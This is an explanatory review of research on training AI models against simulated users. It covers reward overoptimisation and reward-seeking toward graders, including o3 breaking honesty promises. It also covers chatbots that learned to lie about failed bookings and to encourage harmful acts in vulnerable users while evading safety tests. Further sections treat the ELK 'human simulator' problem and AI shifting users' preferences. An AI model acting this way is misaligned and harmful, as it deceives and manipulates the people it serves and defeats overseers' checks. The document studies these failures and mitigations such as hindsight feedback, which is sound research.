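A rising reward shows that an assistant is getting better with its simulated users, but real people may not benefit. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues measured the benefit by training assistants with different simulators and testing them on people.

### The same training with different users

Every assistant in the main experiment started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Each assistant held simulated conversations of up to five turns and trained with GRPO on scores from the two judge models. The judges rated whether the replies addressed the user's goal and were useful and clear. One run used about 100,000 conversations and took roughly three days on eight graphics processors.

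Only the simulated user differed. The researchers built four versions from one 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player followed a prompt to act as a human user with a given goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
- A second role-player had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a message that a real ChatGPT user had written.
- A third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
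- The learned simulator was fine-tuned on the user's side of 268,636 real conversations with ChatGPT. Its conversations also opened with real messages.

The researchers then paired every assistant with every simulator. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes the final reply, and three other models judge it against a list of about 11 requirements. The table's first two columns of results are judges' scores out of 100.

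| Simulator used in training | Tested with basic role-player | Tested with learned simulator | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
| Role-player, real openings | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Role-player, real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Learned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

The four trained assistants look almost equally good when the basic role-player acts as the test user. Large differences between them appear only when the learned simulator takes that role. A developer who tested an assistant with the same simulator used to train it, as many earlier studies did, could not have seen this problem.

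### What 283 people preferred

For the human test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side, in random positions. The participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. The study compared the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the learned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair, making at least 450 choices in total.

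The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points in its simulated score, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant. It won 50.6% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8) against the untrained one and 57.3% (±3.8) against the one trained with the role-player. Participants often called its replies more personal and more attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary.

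This is good evidence that training against a simulator can help real users, and that the result depends on the simulator. The benefit is modest, since people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about four times in ten. The study also covers only small assistants and short writing tasks in English, and it doesn't measure whether the replies people liked were the ones that served them best.

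The two assistants in the human test also differed in the opening messages used in their training, not just in the simulator. The basic role-player wrote its own openings, while the learned simulator's conversations began with real ones. On WildBench, using real openings alone closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two trained assistants. Some of the improvement people noticed may therefore come from real first messages, which are much easier to obtain than a trained simulator.

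### What makes a simulator useful for training

The learned simulator helped most with open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player, by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. The two assistants did not differ reliably in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on responding to the user.

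A larger role-player did not reliably produce a better assistant. With personas and real openings, using a newer 32-billion-parameter model as the role-player raised the WildBench result only from 57.7% to 59.2%. This fits the earlier finding that more capable assistant models are not reliably better at playing users. Larger learned simulators did help, raising the result from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 64.8% with 32 billion.

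Suh and colleagues also compared the simulators' messages with real users' messages on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to real users in meaning, message length and when they stopped replying tended to train better assistants, but there was no such pattern for word length or capitalisation. A high score on a measure of resemblance, such as the User-Sim Index, therefore does not guarantee that a simulator will train a good assistant.

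A harder test for simulation is to compare it with training that uses no simulated user. The researchers cut real conversations off at different points, had an assistant write only the next reply, and used the same judges to score it. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant trained with the learned simulator, and did better than all three assistants trained with role-players. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored higher than the one trained without a simulator with all five test users, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The human study did not include the assistant trained without a simulator, so we don't know from it whether people would notice the benefit of simulating whole conversations.

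The advantage of learned simulators may also depend on the rest of the training. Naous and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant that Suh and colleagues used in a smaller version of their experiment, and both teams tested it on WildBench. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant scored 42.9% when trained with the learned simulator and 37.8% when trained with the role-player with real openings, a difference of 5.1 points. Naous and colleagues also used real openings, but the difference between their fine-tuned simulator and their role-player was only 0.8 points (40.6% to 39.8%) when the same judge supplied the rewards for both. They rewarded the assistant after each turn rather than once per conversation, and used different simulators and judges, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

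### Agents trained with MIMESIS

By October 2026, Phan and colleagues had extended this kind of comparison to agents. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS, their purpose-built simulator. They then tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to both. The tests used nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with, five of them general assistant models and four specialised simulators.

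The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine test users, averaging 29.54 to the other agent's 26.10. It scored higher even when the test user was GPT-5.6 (31.10 to 26.85), a model closely related to the one the other agent trained with. This suggests that the MIMESIS agent learned more than how to respond to one particular simulator.

Another method, called coaching, uses the private thoughts that MIMESIS generates. For example, MIMESIS might generate the thought "I already told you my budget" for a simulated customer whose message is only "anything else?". After the conversation, a separate model turns the thought and the message into a short note, such as "use the budget from the first message". A copy of the agent is given the note and rates how likely each word of the agent's reply is. Training then gives more weight to the words that the note makes more likely. The agent doesn't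 receive these notes once it is deployed. Coaching raised the average score to 31.09.

Phan and colleagues do not report testing any of these agents on people. A test with unfamiliar simulators is more informative than one with the training simulator. Suh and colleagues found that the results of such a test agreed with people's preferences, but they studied only three assistants and one kind of task. If all nine simulators share a fault, such as simulating only users who know exactly what they want, an agent can score well with each by relying on it. The trained agents are also compared only with one another, so the experiment shows which simulator is better for training but not how much simulated training would help a customer.

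### Users who leave information out

Real users often leave out details. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent with simulated users who do the same usually doesn't solve this problem. They removed random sentences from a simulated user's replies before the agent saw them, and the simulated user was not told that anything was missing. They chose this method because telling a simulator to be vague might also change what the user knows or wants.

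The agents handled retail requests in τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and travel and restaurant bookings in ToolWOZ. The table gives success rates for an agent with 4 billion parameters.

| User in training | τ²-bench, complete user | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete user | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
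| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Agents trained with incomplete users did no better with such users than agents trained with complete ones. Mixing the two types, or removing more sentences as training went on, did not improve results by more than the variation between repeated runs. Results were similar for the emotional-support assistant trained with harsher simulated users.

On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask questions five times as often after a sentence had gone missing, but barely changed their success. When conversations were replayed from the point where a detail was lost, one well-timed question helped far more than a question after every gap. The agents were poor at recognising what they lacked, and reported as missing about half of the details they had received.

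GRPO also makes this hard to learn, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If a booking succeeds, GRPO reinforces both the turn where the agent asked for the missing date and the turn where it repeated a failed search. Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needed, what was still missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Their training method compares turns that come from different conversations but have notes describing the same situation. If asking for the date tends to lead to a booking and searching again doesn't, asking gets more credit.

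A 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way with incomplete users succeeded in 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks with such users, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. With complete users, it succeeded in 84.1%, compared with 78.7%. Both improvements are smaller than the 6.1-point spread among three runs of a single configuration, so the experiment needs repeating. All of the users were simulated, and real people are more likely to leave out what seems obvious to them, or what they haven't thought about yet, than to omit sentences at random.

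### What the best of 100 outputs really delivers

Even a good simulator makes errors, and training favours the outputs that it mistakenly scores too high. This is the simplest cause of *overoptimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while performance on the real goal stalls or falls.

Suppose an output's simulated score S is its true value V plus an independent error E, and that V and E both follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Measure everything in standard deviations of V, and let r be the correlation between S and V. A developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If mₙ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then

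promised gain = mₙ / r and real gain = mₙ × r.

For 100 outputs, mₙ is about 2.51. With a correlation of 0.85, the winning output promises a gain of 2.95 and delivers 2.13.

| Correlation | Outputs compared | Promised gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 2.95 | 2.13 |
| 0.85 | 10,000 | 4.53 | 3.27 |
| 0.71 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.71 | 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The real gain is r² times the gain the simulator predicts, where r is the correlation between the simulator's scores and the true values. At a correlation of 0.85, 72% of the predicted gain is real. At 0.71, the errors vary as much as the true values do, and only half of the predicted gain is real. The less accurate simulator also predicts a larger gain, because its errors widen the spread of scores. A developer who judged simulators by how much the reward rose in training could therefore choose the less accurate one.

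Both correlations may be too high for a chat assistant. GPT-4's predictions did correlate at 0.85 with actual results across survey experiments, but the simulated satisfaction ratings described earlier correlated at only 0.38 with real users' ratings. If that lower correlation also held for competing replies to one user, the simulator would predict a value of 6.60 for the reply it rated best out of 100, while the real value would be 0.95.

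Even so, the real gain in this calculation never falls. More searching widens the shortfall, but it also continues to find better outputs.

### When further optimisation does harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that the real gain can fall as training continues. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. When the researchers optimised a language model against the smaller models, their scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

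They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which indicates how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score when choosing the best of n answers followed

R = d × (α − β × d).

Here α sets how quickly the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce that gain as d grows. The score peaks when d is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

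Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the decline. Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous can. Suppose 99 outputs in 100 have no error, and the hundredth scores 10 points too high, perhaps because it contains a phrase that simulated users always like. The correlation between score and value is still 0.71. When the highest-scoring of 10 outputs is chosen, the average real gain is 1.39. With 100 outputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the error, and such an output is chosen almost regardless of its real value. The average gain in score rises from 2.25 to 7.33, but the average real gain falls to 1.09.

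Errors are *heavy-tailed* when very large ones are rare but still much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, one output in 10,000 might score 100 points too high, and one in a million 1,000 points too high. A wider search eventually finds these larger errors, and the outputs that have them get the highest scores. There are so few of these outputs that the search can hardly select among them for quality. The score can therefore grow without limit while the real value falls back to that of an average output. With normal errors, a very high score is more likely to combine real quality with a moderate error, so a wider search continues to select for both.

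Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, does not solve this problem when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for standard RLHF. The paper did not examine user simulators, whose errors build up over several turns.

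### Why a measured correlation may not last

Developers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but training depends on its accuracy among the best ones, which can be lower even if the simulator's errors are about the same size. If the errors are normally distributed and the overall correlation between simulated and real reactions is 0.85, the correlation within the top 1% of outputs by simulator score is only about 0.45. It falls because the top 1% excludes most of the poor outputs, which were easy to tell from good ones.

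Training can also produce outputs unlike any in the simulator's data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better. This may be true of every answer in its training data, but beyond some length, more text makes an answer worse, and the model still gives the longer answer a higher score. They expect this kind of failure to account for most of the decline they measured.

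Learned user simulators have the same problem. Suh and colleagues warn that as the assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations into situations where the simulator's replies become unrealistic, and then learn to exploit those replies. They suggest starting simulations in the middle of real conversations and running them for only a few turns. This limits how far errors build up, but an assistant trained this way might not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes several turns later.

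More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable real gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, optimising further adds nothing and may do harm. If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people. As with simulating more people, generating more simulated comparisons would not help.

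A simulated evaluator can also make overoptimisation harder to notice. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheap substitute for human raters so that researchers could compare training methods. A single GPT-4 rater agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But it was far more consistent than a group of people, and experiments with it did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human feedback. A noisier version used 13 differently prompted raters and reversed a quarter of their verdicts at random. With this version, overoptimisation appeared, and the ranking of training methods closely matched the ranking from human data. Matching the average human judgement was not enough to reproduce the effects of training on human feedback, because those effects also depended on the disagreement between raters.

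Gao and colleagues note that their results leave out the gap between a person's verdict and what that person really wanted.

### Learning what the grader wants

The overoptimisation described so far does not require the policy to understand how it is graded, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helping, a model aiming for a high grade behaves the same as one aiming to help.

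The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers used training instead of the prompt to convey these preferences because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

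They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

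None of this training used simulated users, so it does not show that training against them has the same effect. But a simulated user whose reactions supply the reward is also a grader, and an assistant could learn to work out what it rewards. Such an assistant would treat real people well where they want what the simulator rewards, but might not elsewhere. Testing it with more simulated users of the same kind would not reveal this failure.

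## When an accurate prediction rewards manipulation

Overoptimisation exploits a simulator's mistakes, but an accurate simulator can also reward harmful behaviour, because flattery and false claims work on real people. If a customer would give five stars to a chatbot that falsely says it has booked their flight, a perfect simulator predicts five stars, and training on that prediction makes the lie more common.

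### Why targeting a small minority pays

In an invented example, an assistant can answer honestly or manipulatively. Everyone rates an honest answer 7 out of 10. The 2% of users who are vulnerable rate a manipulative answer 10, and the other 98% see through it and rate it 2.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.00 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.16 |
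| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.06 |

With a vulnerable user, the manipulative reply scores 3 points higher. This difference matters more than the average gain of 0.06 because training usually compares replies to the same user. A developer who watches only the average will see a slight improvement.

The assistant can earn more by manipulating users even if it can't identify the vulnerable ones perfectly. If a user has probability p of being vulnerable, manipulation earns 10p + 2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 7 earned without manipulation when p is above 62.5%. Suppose every vulnerable user mentions feeling lonely, and so does one in 100 of the others. About 67% of the users who mention it are vulnerable, so the assistant earns more by manipulating all of them, including the third who aren't vulnerable and will dislike it.

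Making the simulated population more realistic can create this incentive. If the simulator left out unusual people, as many simulators do, manipulation would score 2 with every simulated user, and the assistant would learn to be honest.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can learn to target people in this way. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the Llama model's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

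At first, every simulated user gave feedback that an assistant could exploit. A booking assistant's tool always failed, but users could not see the error message, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted permission. Another chatbot left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering, and a fourth agreed with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

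The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, describing them as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one version, the two groups differed only in an arbitrary preference for red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another, half the users were vulnerable but both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

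Standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language missed the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions did not resemble messages from the users it had learned to target. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning was little help either, since the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Using other models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data had mixed results.

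The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation and tested no real people. They acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. Their argument requires only that a small minority of people give exploitable feedback, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

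Paid evaluators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Training with detailed personas removes this protection, because the details that help an assistant suit its advice to a person can also help it find that person's weaknesses.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a milder, more commercial kind of approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each picked one.

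One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's written comments. GPT-4o then compared messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories with the source material and flagged harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
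|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
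| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell under both methods, even as the posts became more popular with the simulated audience.

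Training that made a model less honest did not always make it more successful, although the paper's title suggests such a trade. When Qwen trained on choices alone, its rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. The abstract makes the link look more consistent by combining figures from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from training on choices alone and the rise from training that included comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

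The simulated audience is also a weak substitute for a real one. Since one language model made all the choices, the 20 personas probably shared many of its errors. They also saw only the messages, not the sources, so they couldn't check the listing if a pitch invented a silicone case for a watch. El and Zou note that real people can use outside knowledge to penalise invented claims.

They had people judge one combination, the sales pitches Llama wrote after training on choices and comments. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulator was accurate in this case. GPT-4o flagged false claims in only about 27 of the trained model's 1,024 pitches, compared with 23 before training, so people's preference must have come mostly from something else. The experiments show that training for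 an audience's approval can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often a real audience would reward the falsehoods.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Anyone who judges an AI can react only to what they observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that plans actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some plans produce a good picture by tampering with the cameras, and the AI's model of the world may contain information about the tampering. The problem is how to train the AI to report it.

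Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond in a guarded room to illustrate the difficulty. In one future the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it still there. Someone asks the AI whether the diamond is on its pedestal. A *direct translator* answers from the AI's own information about the room, so it says yes in the first case and no in the second. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe, so it says yes both times. The two give the same answers to every question that people can judge correctly, so people cannot use those questions to tell which one training has produced.

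The same problem affects a reward based on simulated reactions. Write o(a) for everything the evaluator observes after the AI's output a. The evaluator's response depends on the output only through o(a), so

if o(a) = o(b), then R(a) = R(b).

The hacked camera and the safe diamond therefore get the same reward, however accurately the simulator predicts the evaluator. If hacking the camera is easier than protecting the diamond, training can favour the hack. "Human simulator" here means a strategy that the policy might learn, not the separate user simulator that the developer builds. But a reward based on predicted approval directly rewards that strategy.

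The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving the problem and awarded 32 prizes. One proposal was to reward answers that vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both futures. A dishonest model could get around this by choosing at random among the answers that fit what the camera shows. Another proposal was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. If a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, a little faster on each attempt, the human simulator's answer flips as soon as the screen moves too fast for the camera to catch. But an AI might represent the world in sentences, where a change as small as adding "not" can greatly alter the meaning, so honest answers could also change abruptly. These objections describe unfavourable cases that could occur, and don't show that every proposal would fail in practice.

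In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove the more general result that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. An honest AI gives its own best estimate, while another AI gives the answer that the evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both AIs can earn full marks, and they differ only later, in cases where the evaluators would be wrong.

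The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but such training might still often produce an honest model. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling the model how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth. But it could instead extrapolate to a person who is harder to fool and still fallible.

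### When the AI changes what people want

So far the AI has affected only what the user believes or how they rate it. An AI can also change the user's goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

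Bob's original self scores each showing −100, and his changed self scores it +100. Assume that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system acts three times. The total depends on which self does the scoring.

| Whose judgement counts | Show theories three times | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +300 | 0 |

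A perfect simulator would predict all of these scores correctly, but its predictions wouldn't determine which row to use. Choosing a row is like choosing a rule for combining the judgements of people who disagree, except that here the AI can change someone into a person whose judgement then counts in its favour.

Even the seemingly safest choice, using Bob's original judgement, rewards the system for keeping him a conspiracy theorist if he begins as one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Following people's original wishes can also lead them into lives they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. An AI that follows his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

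Planning further ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and a longer view would correct this. But in Bob's case, judging him moment by moment rewards the change only if the system looks at least three steps ahead, because the first showing loses 100 points.

The researchers compared eight objectives and found serious problems with all of them. One of the most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened had the AI done nothing. This protects Bob from the recommendation system, but it can prevent a tutor or therapist from helping someone whose present self would object. A harmful change and a welcome one could produce the same scores, so we can't tell education from manipulation by the scores alone.

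### Asking after the consequences

The main response to misleading approval is to ask for it later. *Hindsight feedback* is a judgement that an evaluator gives after seeing the consequences of the AI's output. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shopping assistant learned to make false claims when it trained on immediate ratings, propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS. A final version of the paper appeared in July 2026. The procedure has five steps:

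1. A real or simulated customer consults the assistant.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the television really has the resolution the customer needed.
4. An evaluator sees the result and judges the service.
5. Training makes the kind of service that the evaluator preferred more likely.

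In the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B acted as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. It compared two conversations at a time and produced 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. In the shop, a Llama 2 assistant trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, but its customers' average welfare was −0.71 on a scale where 1 is the best possible purchase. With hindsight, ratings were lower and average welfare was 0.18. In two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered welfare, while training with hindsight raised welfare.

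The paper includes a theorem about how much an evaluator gains from seeing further ahead. Suppose the evaluator compares two histories and sees N steps of consequences for each. Let ΔR be the true difference in value between them, including everything that happens later. The chance that the evaluator prefers the first history lies between the two values of

σ(β × (ΔR ± ε)), where ε = γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

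Here σ is the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better history. Each step's value lies between r_min and r_max, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later steps. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error ε is then 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator makes almost the same choices as someone who had seen the whole future.

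The proof assumes that later events count for steadily less, that no single event has unlimited value, and that the evaluator's mistakes follow the curve. It also assumes that the evaluator's preferences stay fixed and that the consequences shown are the real ones. A separate argument covers simulated consequences. An assistant can make a customer too optimistic about a television, but it cannot change a world model's forecast if the model is not given the conversation. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes, unless they change what the customer buys.

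Liang and colleagues tested the assistants with 200 participants, each given a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. After choosing a product, participants rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

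| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Welfare (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so even a perfect prediction of them would have failed to reveal the harm. A separate check suggests that the simulator predicted people in this shop well. In all ten scenarios, its preference between two assistants matched that of the majority of 30 participants.

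This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when a short delay reveals a fact the user cares about. But participants chose from a few prepared questions, received prepared answers and had no need for the product. The task took about five minutes, so the results don't show that a simulator can forecast how a career change or a year of health advice will turn out.

### Wrong forecasts and changed standards

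RLHS can tolerate some inaccuracy in the forecasts. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, average welfare in the shop fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the forecasts there were simple, since they mostly depended on whether a product had a particular feature.

A consistent error about consequences could do more damage. Suppose a thorough insurance policy is worth 0.6 to a customer and a cheap one 0.4, but the world model predicts 0.8 for the cheap one because it underestimates how often the insurer refuses claims. The assistant can't change this forecast, but it can influence which policy the customer buys, so training would reward it for recommending the cheap one, and the simulated customers would be pleased with the result. Hindsight removes the reward for giving customers false hopes about a choice, but training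 can still reward the assistant for steering them towards choices that the world model overrates.

Hindsight can also be accurate but incomplete. In the main version of RLHS, the customer learns about the product they bought but not about the others. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so using it would not reveal that the cheaper model also qualified. Showing the evaluator all the products would fix this in a shop, but nobody can list everything a person might have done instead of following an AI's advice about a relationship.

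The theorem assumes fixed preferences, but an AI can change what a person wants before they judge it in hindsight. In the shop example, the instructions fixed what the customer needed. A companion chatbot, however, might persuade a user over six months that friends are not worth the trouble. Looking back, the user may sincerely approve, as Bob does in the last row of the table. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging by final preferences gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. More hindsight would make this problem worse if it gave the AI more time to change the user.

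A developer could show the simulated outcome to a copy of the user from before the first conversation. That copy might object to losing friends, but it might also object to changes that the user has good reasons to welcome, such as giving up a prejudice. The developer could instead simulate how the person would have changed without the AI and ask that version to judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar objective and found that it rules out improvements that only the AI could bring about. This approach would also require accurate forecasts of the person's life both with and without the AI over months or years.

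### The same model can protect or persuade

Simulated people can help developers find manipulative behaviour before it reaches real users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Both measures are necessary because a model may use manipulative tactics that fail, or change people's minds by giving them good information. Accurate simulated people would make such tests cheaper and spare volunteers from harmful attempts to manipulate them.

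*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks how a simulated person's connected beliefs change during an argument. A language-model judge gave its conversations an average score of 81.3 for resembling human ones, compared with 80.0 for real conversations and about 64 for two simpler simulators. A high score does not prove that the simulated beliefs change when a real person's would. But if they did, a political campaign could use the simulator to find the most effective argument for each voter, whether or not the argument was true.

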